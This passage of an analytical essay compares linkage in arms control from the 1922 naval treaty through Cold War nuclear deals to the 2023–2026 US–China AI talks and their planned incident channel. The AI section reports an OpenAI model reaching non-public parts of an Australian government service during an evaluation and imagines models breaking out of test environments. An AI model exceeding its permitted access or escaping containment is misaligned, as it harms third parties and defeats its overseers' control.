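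The powers had so many reasons to agree that it is hard to tell how much the political terms contributed. Bruce Berkowitz argued in 1987 that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because voters and legislatures would have stopped the race anyway. Maurer disagrees. The British Cabinet had reluctantly decided to compete, and Harding told a journalist a month before the conference that the United States would join the race if the others refused a deal. Maurer considers the link between ships, China and the alliance essential. He is probably right about the alliance, given how strongly the Americans objected to it. His case is weaker on China, because Japan and Britain had financial reasons to limit their fleets whatever happened there.

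### Manchuria and the end of the naval treaty

Harding told the Senate that the treaties were closely related but "not interdependent", so breaking one would not automatically cancel the others. The naval treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and a country had to give two years' notice to leave.

In September 1931 Japanese army officers in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, blew up a short stretch of railway and blamed the Chinese. The army used the explosion as an excuse to conquer the region, in clear breach of the Nine-Power Treaty. The United States refused to recognise the conquest but did not try to reverse it. The Washington treaties had no means of enforcement, and the freeze on bases had left American forces weak in the area. *A Naval View* had warned of this in 1922, describing the western Pacific as "a localized experiment in disarmament" in which everyone except Japan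 would have to rely on promises.

The naval treaty lasted five years longer than the political settlement. Japan tried to keep Manchuria out of naval negotiations. Early in 1934 its foreign minister, Hirota Koki, told parliament that Manchuria was "a closed issue" and that he could not imagine it causing controversy at the next naval conference. He also doubted that ratios were a sensible way to limit navies, according to *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It walked out of the next conference in January 1936 after the other powers refused it naval equality, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

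Opposition within the Japanese navy also helped end the treaty. Many officers had never accepted the 60 percent ratio. On the day Japan agreed to it, Kato Kanji was heard shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, and his opponents gradually gained control of naval policy. They might have ended the treaty in 1936 even if the army had stayed out of Manchuria. The conquest made renewal still less likely, because Japan now needed a stronger fleet to defend what it had taken, and the United States had more reason to oppose one.

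The memorandum of 1936 shows another drawback of linkage. Britain proposed that the three countries keep Article XIX as a separate agreement after the naval treaty expired. The American officials at the meeting opposed the idea, even though they had no plans to fortify the Philippines and the army's representative called the islands indefensible. Norman Davis said that the freeze had been "merely a link in a chain" that Japan had broken in several places. Eugene Dooman, a State Department specialist on Japan, argued that the United States had granted the freeze as a concession in a larger bargain and should not continue it without getting something in return.

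The officials had other reasons too. Norman Davis expected talks about bases to lead to a non-aggression pact that would leave Japan free to threaten the Soviet Union. But they rejected the freeze largely because the wider agreement had collapsed, even though keeping it would have required them to give up almost nothing. The freeze had helped to win Japan's agreement in 1921, and being part of that bargain now made it harder to save.

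Maurer thinks that Britain and the United States made a serious mistake by clinging to naval limits in the 1930s when they should have been rearming. That criticism applies to the treaty's last few years. For most of the 1920s, the treaty prevented a race to build battleships, and the United States might never have signed it without the political terms.

### The Anglo-German agreement of 1935

In June 1935 Britain tried limiting naval arms without a political settlement. Under the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, Germany accepted a fleet of no more than 35 percent of British tonnage, with a higher limit for submarines. The 35 percent limit was far below the battleship ratio Tirpitz had accepted in 1913, and Germany again asked for no written promise of neutrality.

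The two governments nevertheless expected different political results. Britain hoped to keep German naval growth predictable and to draw Germany into wider arms agreements. Hitler hoped the agreement would lead to an understanding under which Britain would let Germany expand in eastern Europe. The French were angry that Britain had released Germany from the naval limits in the Treaty of Versailles without French consent.

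On 28 April 1939, four weeks after Britain promised to support Poland, Hitler cancelled the agreement. He said it had rested on the belief that Britain and Germany would never fight each other again, and that British policy had destroyed that belief. This was partly a pretext, since he had approved a building programme in January that would have broken the limit anyway. But he had wanted British neutrality all along, and he treated it as a condition of the agreement even though it was never written down as one.

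## Cold War arms agreements with and without political conditions

At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, the naval powers settled political disputes and agreed to limit their battleships. The United States and the Soviet Union could not settle their political disputes during the Cold War, because neither would give up its position in Europe or its allies elsewhere. They still negotiated over nuclear weapons, and one side or the other often attached a political demand. The outcome depended a good deal on whether the government making the demand also wanted the arms agreement for its own sake.

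### The test ban and the non-aggression pact

In the summer of 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted NATO and the Warsaw Treaty, the rival military alliances in Europe, to sign a non-aggression pact. The promise was mild, but like the neutrality pledge of 1912, it worried an ally. West Germany did not recognise East Germany, a Warsaw Treaty member. According to Time's *Cold War*, the West German government feared that a pact would raise East Germany's diplomatic standing and weaken the hope of reunification.

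President Kennedy wanted to stop nuclear tests. On 2 July 1963, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered to ban them in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Leaving out underground tests avoided a long dispute about inspections on Soviet territory. But Khrushchev also proposed a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. An American official's summary, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, describes the two proposals as "linked ambiguously".

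Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official, to negotiate in Moscow alongside Lord Hailsham, the British science minister. Harriman stopped in London on the way. As Harriman (1963) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed that they should try to conclude a test ban "untied to other issues". The two governments also agreed to take up the test ban first, then the spread of nuclear weapons, and the pact last. Macmillan suggested dropping the word "pact" to make the idea easier for the West Germans to accept.

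Khrushchev opened the talks on 15 July by listing the documents he hoped the delegates would prepare, including ones on a test ban, the pact, disarmament and a German peace treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. But he did not press Harriman on the pact. Harriman told Washington that Khrushchev was clearly ready to go ahead without it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

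The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pressed harder on 17 July, asking for the two agreements to be signed simultaneously. Harriman and Hailsham replied that they could explore a pact but could not commit their allies to one. They also wanted any pact to protect Western access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany. Gromyko said that this would raise the issues of East German sovereignty and the peace treaty, and he objected to adding extra subjects to the pact. The Americans likewise objected to adding the pact to the test ban. That night Harriman warned in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Moscow might hold up the test ban to get its way.

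The delegates had less trouble trading concessions within the test ban itself. Harriman wanted a right to withdraw, which he said would help Kennedy win the Senate's consent. Gromyko seemed willing to grant it if the Americans gave up an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, an exchange that no ally had to approve.

The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* records that on 22 July Hailsham argued that a signed test ban would make it easier to persuade the allies about non-aggression. The next day Gromyko met Hailsham and Harriman privately and conceded that his government was "prepared not to make one contingent upon other", according to Harriman in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23*. In return, Gromyko accepted their word that Washington and London would consult their allies and make a serious effort.

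The three governments still had to agree on what the communiqué would say about the pact. Harriman thought the Americans should accept Gromyko's wording because Gromyko had dropped the condition. Kennedy disagreed. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that he did not want to appear committed to achieving a pact, and that Washington believed the Russians wanted the treaty too much to break off talks over a paragraph. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, told Harriman to delete the phrase "with the object of achieving agreement" and gave him a weaker phrase, expressing only hope, in case the Soviets refused.

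The final text, in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), was a compromise. The three governments would consult their allies about continuing the discussions "with the purpose of achieving agreement satisfactory to all participants". This was close to the Soviet wording, but "satisfactory to all participants" allowed any member of NATO to block an agreement. Khrushchev was still asking Kennedy for the pact in a letter reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, but he never got it. The test ban took effect on 10 October.

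Khrushchev could drop his demand because he had another reason to want the treaty. By 18 July Harriman thought this reason was the Soviet Union's quarrel with China over leadership of the communist world, in which Khrushchev hoped to isolate China as the one country refusing to sign. In the terms of the earlier bargaining example, the Soviet Union, unlike Germany in 1912, gained from the arms agreement by itself.

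The treaty also made it somewhat harder to link its limits to political disputes later. A country could withdraw, on three months' notice, only if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" threatened its supreme interests. Each country would judge this for itself, but a dispute over Berlin would have been a weak reason to withdraw. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, would have been a much stronger reason, but none of the three original signatories withdrew.

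But the treaty did little to limit either country's arsenal. Both countries went on testing underground, and Gromyko told Harriman that the ban was not even the beginning of disarmament. Its success shows that rivals can reach a modest agreement without a political guarantee, but it is weaker evidence that they could agree to deep cuts the same way.

### Nixon and Kissinger's linkage

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet Union wanted talks on limiting long-range nuclear missiles. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to use this interest to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and Soviet restraint over Berlin. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the documents on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) describes the talks as partly a way for them to gain leverage.

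Nixon explained the policy to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 17 February. In the American record, in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, he described it more mildly than its reputation suggests. He said that agreement on one issue did not have to depend on settling others, but that progress in one area was bound to affect the rest. For example, trouble in Berlin would make the Senate less likely to approve the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia had already delayed the treaty once.

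That was probably a correct prediction about American politics, but Nixon also set conditions. According to the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a classified history by State Department historians, he told Dobrynin that a summit should be linked to progress on the Middle East, Vietnam and arms talks. The next day Kissinger wrote to Nixon, "we have the 'linkage.' Our problem is how to play it." An American diplomat who had attended the meeting thought the Soviets were uneasy about what linkage meant. They had some reason to be, since Nixon had described linkage as both a fact of life and a demand.

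Linkage achieved little on Vietnam. The arms talks opened in November 1969 without the Soviet help that Nixon wanted. In April 1970 he sent troops into Cambodia, which made him less popular at home, and he began to want a summit as a dramatic gesture of peace. Dobrynin then stalled and raised other issues, which Kissinger took to be Soviet conditions for a meeting. "They were playing our game of 1969," Kissinger later wrote. Nixon now wanted a summit more than Brezhnev did, so Moscow could use linkage to seek concessions from him.

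The Soviets also tried to attach a political aim to a technical proposal. In June 1970 they suggested an agreement on preventing accidental war that, in the study's view, they intended to direct against China. Nixon rejected it. In September 1971 the two countries signed a plainer agreement, which contained no promise about China and required each to notify the other at once of an accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

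Linkage worked better on Berlin. In January 1971 Kissinger proposed tying progress on Berlin to SALT, and SALT to a freeze in the Soviet missile build-up. In May the Soviet government agreed to limit missile defences and offensive missiles at the same time, though it had previously wanted to deal with defences first. In September the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France signed an agreement that protected civilian traffic to West Berlin.

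SALT may not have been the main reason for the Berlin agreement. The West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, had signed a treaty with Moscow that accepted Europe's post-war borders, but he would not complete its ratification without a satisfactory agreement on Berlin. Moscow wanted the treaty badly. This was enabling linkage, because the Soviet Union could concede something on access to the city in return for recognition of the borders. Nothing Washington offered in SALT would have compensated Moscow in the same way for abandoning North Vietnam.

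### The mining of Haiphong

Kissinger visited China secretly in July 1971, and the following month Brezhnev invited Nixon to Moscow. The two governments set the summit for May 1972. At the end of March 1972, North Vietnam used Soviet weapons to launch a large offensive against South Vietnam.

Kissinger flew to Moscow on 20 April, mainly to discuss the Vietnam War. Nixon sent him several messages telling him not to talk about anything else if those discussions went badly. They did, but Kissinger discussed SALT anyway. Brezhnev offered a five-year freeze on offensive missiles, including those on submarines. Nixon was angry at Kissinger's conduct but accepted the results, so the two men in effect dropped the linkage they had invented.

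On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was bombing the Hanoi area again and mining the harbour at Haiphong. Kissinger had expected the Soviets to cancel the summit in response, and had proposed that Nixon cancel it first to avoid humiliation. John Connally, the treasury secretary, persuaded them both that Washington would then get the blame. Three days after the announcement, Nixon met the Soviet trade minister and learned that the summit was still on. When Nixon reached Moscow on 22 May, Brezhnev told him that going ahead had not been easy.

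On 26 May, 18 days after the mining was announced, they signed the two SALT I agreements. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes one as a treaty of unlimited duration restricting missile defences and the other as a five-year freeze on certain offensive weapons.

Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the leadership was too committed to the summit to seriously consider cancelling it. Nixon's opening to China had made good relations with Washington more valuable to Moscow. Shevchenko also said that Soviet military leaders hoped to spend less on missiles while they caught up technologically, though Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an American official who attended the summit, noted that Soviet arms spending never levelled off. The West German parliament was also about to vote on Brandt's treaty, and a new crisis could have led it to reject the treaty.

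Brezhnev would have lost far more by cancelling the summit than a government loses by walking out of talks on a hotline. Large agreements are harder to reach than small ones, but governments can also be less willing to let political demands block them, because they have more to lose.

### Congress and Jackson–Vanik

Nixon and Kissinger could drop a political condition when it became inconvenient, but Congress wrote one into law. In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a heavy tax on educated people who wanted to emigrate, most of whom were Jewish. In October the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny the lower tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

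The threat had some effect. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and almost 35,000 Jews emigrated that year. Kissinger argued that private diplomacy had achieved this and that a public ultimatum would undo it. Jackson's supporters could reply that Moscow dropped the tax only after Congress became involved.

President Ford signed the amendment into law in January 1975, as part of the Trade Act of 1974. Within two weeks the Soviet government refused to bring the trade agreement into force on those terms. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 in 1975. It rose to about 51,000 in 1979, while the Senate was considering a second SALT treaty, and fell to around 1,000 a year in the mid-1980s. The law did not change, so emigration seems to have depended more on the general state of US–Soviet relations.

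The dispute did not stop the arms talks. Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974, when the amendment was close to passing. But détente lost one of its main economic attractions for Moscow. Congress did not lift the amendment for Russia until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union and its emigration controls had gone.

### Reykjavik and the intermediate-range missiles

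At Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to President Reagan that their countries halve their long-range nuclear forces and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, Reagan would have to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

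Gorbachev linked one kind of weapon to another rather than to a political guarantee. His link had a logic that Nixon's lacked, because an American defence would have a better chance of stopping Soviet long-range missiles if there were fewer of them. Haas would have called this substantive linkage. But the argument was much weaker for intermediate-range missiles, most of which threatened targets in Europe and Asia.

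On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on those missiles separately. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom he had recently released from internal exile, had publicly urged him that month to stop holding up arms cuts in order to prevent American missile defences. Sakharov thought that an attacker could always overwhelm or evade such defences at much lower cost.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed each side to inspect the other's sites. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Reagan had conceded nothing on missile defence, but Gorbachev had good reason to sign because the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach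 Soviet territory within minutes.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on cuts in long-range weapons until July 1991. By then, the Soviet Union had stopped insisting on a new agreement about missile defence. Instead, it declared that it might leave the 1991 treaty if the United States abandoned the 1972 limits on missile defences. The two issues remained connected even though one had been taken out of the text.

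### SALT II after Afghanistan

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, a ceiling that would later fall to 2,250, and set lower limits for missiles with several warheads. Carter's administration tried to keep the talks separate from other disputes, but did not entirely succeed. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later wrote that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden", the region where Soviet advisers and Cuban troops had helped Ethiopia fight Somalia in 1977–78.

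Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979, and Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the SALT II treaty, which it never approved. He was protesting against the invasion, but he was also avoiding a probable defeat. The treaty already had strong opponents in the Senate, and after the invasion he had little chance of winning the two-thirds majority he needed.

Both governments said they would respect the treaty as long as the other did. Even Reagan, who had campaigned against it, continued this policy. In 1985 he ordered the navy to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not put the United States over a limit. The Soviet Union also retired older missiles and submarines, but it kept about 2,500 launchers and bombers and never made the required cut to 2,250. Washington accused it of other violations, including deploying a forbidden new type of missile. In November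 1986, almost a year after the treaty would have expired, the United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits.

The limits lasted this long partly because they interfered little with either side's plans and each side could check most of them by satellite. Observing them was also politically easier for Reagan than ratification would have been. Senators who voted for the treaty would have had to defend an agreement with a government that had just invaded its neighbour.

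### Rules for ships at sea

On 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent accidents, known as the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their warships had been following and harassing each other for years, and some had collided. According to the Reagan Library study, naval officials wrote the agreement almost entirely alone.

Under the agreement, ships watching each other had to keep far enough apart to avoid collisions. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Each government would warn of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft, and officers from the two navies would meet every year to review complaints. The agreement was a clear example of a narrow technical agreement because it did not limit the number of ships or say where they could go.

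The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was soon tested. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, large American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. The annual meetings under the agreement continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, although Washington had cut back many other contacts. The two governments postponed the 1985 meeting in a quarrel after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, but they held it later.

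Sean Lynn-Jones, who was critical of Anglo-German détente, studied the agreement in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985). He gave much of the credit to the two navies, which wanted to protect their ships and handled complaints professionally and privately. A protest is also less effective if few people notice it. These advantages are not always enough, as the history of US–China military hotlines shows. The rules also did not settle political disputes. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet coastal waters. They settled that question separately the next year.

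### New START and the war in Ukraine

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume.

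On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said that the United States was trying to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. He argued that it made no sense to let American inspectors visit such bases. The complaint about the bases was somewhat related to the treaty, because the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, but he was mainly using blocking linkage to protest against Western support for Ukraine.

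Russia said it would stay within New START's numerical limits until the treaty expired, but it stopped sending the data that would have helped Washington check, and Washington then withheld its own. CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* explains that missiles and bombers could still be counted fairly well by satellite, but warheads were much harder to count without inspections. In January 2025 the American government reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) argues, however, that the expectation of compliance still influenced both countries' behaviour.

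The Biden administration offered in 2023 to discuss nuclear arms without waiting to settle other disputes. Russia refused, saying it could not separate arms control from the West's policy on Ukraine. But in September 2025, as Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Putin did not ask for anything on Ukraine.

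This time Washington did not take up the offer. President Trump first said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were close to an informal arrangement, though both presidents still had to approve it. Hours later Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

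The American government now also wants to limit Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and newer systems, which New START did not cover, and to include China. These demands all concern nuclear weapons, so the linkage is substantive, but each one makes agreement harder. China refuses to take part at this stage and says that the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals first (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). China has more than 600 warheads, whereas the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but he has not done so.

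Nothing legally binding has replaced New START, so either government can abandon the old limits without breaking a treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that his country would keep to them only as long as the United States did.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and did not announce arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). In December Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control agreements, wrote in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Washington was still not negotiating with Russia or China. He added that the three governments have since 2010 belonged to a similar nuclear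 dialogue with Britain and France, which has produced no tangible results on arms control.

### The cases compared

| Case | Linked issue | Who linked it | Outcome | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | NATO–Warsaw Treaty non-aggression pact | Khrushchev | He dropped the condition, and the three governments signed | The test ban, but no pact |
| SALT I, 1969–72 | Vietnam and Berlin | Nixon and Kissinger | Agreement on Berlin, little Soviet help on Vietnam, and SALT I signed anyway | The limits on missile defences, until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
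| US–Soviet trade agreement, 1972–75 | Freedom to emigrate | Congress | Moscow rejected the agreement | The arms talks, and the law itself until 2012 |
| Reykjavik and the INF Treaty, 1986–87 | Limits on missile defence | Gorbachev | No deal in 1986, then a treaty after he untied the issues | The INF Treaty, until the United States withdrew in 2019 over a Russian violation |
| SALT II, 1979–86 | Invasion of Afghanistan | Carter | The Senate never approved the treaty | Most of the limits, until November 1986 |
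| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | None | Nobody | The navies applied the rules through several crises | The rules and the annual meetings, through the Cold War |
| New START, 2022–26 | Western support for Ukraine | Putin | Inspections and data exchanges stopped, and the treaty expired | Russia's conditional promise to keep to the limits |
| A successor to New START, 2026 | Chinese participation and other Russian nuclear weapons | Trump | No negotiations by December 2026 | A promise of dialogue on nuclear risks |

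## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI risk

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders made promises about AI at five summits. None of these promises is a treaty or otherwise legally binding, and most commit the two countries only to talk.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House said the aim was to address the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese government described the result as an intergovernmental dialogue, which suggests something more permanent. Neither government promised to change how it built or used AI, so the agreement only required their officials to meet.

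The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and Yang Tao, a senior foreign ministry official, led the Chinese one. According to 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a programme by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, the two sides discussed AI's risks and how the world should govern it.

The two governments disagreed more in the statements they issued at the time. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. An American official had already told reporters that the restrictions were not up for negotiation. So the wider rivalry came up at the first meeting. The delegations still talked, but they issued no joint statement, and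 no second round followed before Biden left office in January 2025.

Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the nuclear point in almost the same words.

This was the first promise about AI itself, but neither country had to give up much to make it. The United States had adopted much the same policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and there is no sign that China planned to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Under the promise, either country may still use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act on a false warning from an AI system would still formally be in control. Neither country can inspect the other's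 nuclear command systems, so neither can check that the other is keeping its word.

### Starting again in 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI. Xi and Biden had agreed to the same thing two and a half years earlier. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that the two governments also agreed in principle that month to set up a line of communication for AI incidents.

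The first talks on AI under Trump took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) lists the participants in the trade round as Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, said that He and Bessent had held the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, and that follow-up work would continue through the same mechanism.

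Diplomats and security officials handled AI in 2024, but the people who negotiate tariffs now handle it. These negotiators are more senior than the delegates in Geneva were and have better access to the two presidents. But because the same few people handle both subjects, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks even if neither government meant to link them.

### The Washington texts, line by line

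Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met. The White House published the American text in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) on the last evening of the visit, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both texts.

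| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" one | The same |
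| What counts as an incident | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Safety standards or limits on AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The sentences are so alike that the two governments almost certainly negotiated them together. If so, they probably also agreed on what to leave out. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control at the summit, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). The agreed sentences mention neither guardrails nor human control. Trump avoided any restriction on American companies, and Xi got a regular forum where he could raise the subject again.

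The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government kept writing "AI", even in English. The difference matters little in itself, but it is a small reason to be careful about relying on one government's account of what both agreed.

Both texts call the next meeting an "exchange", which could mean a conversation between the two presidents. But *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it the next "round", which sounds more like a meeting of delegations.

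Besides AI talks, the Chinese list of results in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) includes tariff cuts, cooperation against drug trafficking and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The leaders announced these results together in September, but neither government's published summary makes the AI talks depend on any of the others. In 1912, by contrast, Germany would not discuss naval limits without a British pledge of neutrality.

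The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government has said which communication line officials should use if an AI system caused a military accident.

The summit ended "without a formal AI agreement", as the Institute for Security and Technology put it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also found no major breakthroughs, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. Such groups can be useful without a formal agreement, provided that they meet.

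### The incident channel

It is unclear whether the incident channel is working. Rudd said in the CCTV programme of 5 October that he understood it had already started. But in a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two countries had agreed to establish. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), he said in the same speech that he hoped to build it with China. Bessent was in a better position to know, so most likely officials have done no more than exchange contact details. There is no public report of anyone using the channel.

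EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel, what kind of incident would require a warning or how the other side should respond. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

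Cold War agreements settled such details early. American and Soviet negotiators signed the memorandum on the Moscow–Washington hotline in June 1963, and the line opened in August. An annex set out the cable route and the equipment at each end. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents specified what would trigger it, an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. "AI incident" is much harder to define. It could mean a model that escapes from a test, a cyberattack by criminals using a model, or a mistake by a military system.

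Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of, so the channel will depend on how quickly companies find incidents and report them to their own governments. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. According to 陈, OpenAI did not notice until August and did not tell Australia until 10 September. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about this incident, since the victim was a third country.

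The channel would cost little to install, but either government might have to reveal sensitive information to use it. To warn China that an American model had broken out of its test environment, for example, Washington would have to disclose something about what the model could do and how its developer had failed to contain it. Both governments would therefore be tempted to report only incidents that the other was going to discover anyway. Even those reports would have some value, because a prompt explanation could stop the other side from assuming the worst.

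### Did the November round take place?

Bessent set out an American agenda for the next talks in his 10 November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not mention those subjects.

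Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, suggested starting by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust might prevent even that. Some testing methods would be awkward to share. For example, a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain the knowledge the testers want to keep from spreading.

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place or said who attended. As of 17 November, they had not set a separate date for it. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month.

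The governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The Korea Times took the text that the White House published in September to refer to that meeting, and Bessent had said that he would discuss "super intelligence" with Chinese officials while he was there. If they do regard it that way, both governments technically kept their promise, but a summit is a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists, because two presidents with tariffs, oil and Iran to discuss are unlikely to compare methods of testing models.

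### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They reached two understandings on AI there, which the public knows about mainly from American television interviews.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Undefined guardrails don't require either country to do anything, so neither can violate them. Still, Trump's position had shifted slightly since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails.

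Trump's position had not changed much. On the same day, he told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents these as different approaches to governing AI. They are, but they leave room for a deal, because Trump could reject worldwide rules and still accept a few between the two countries.

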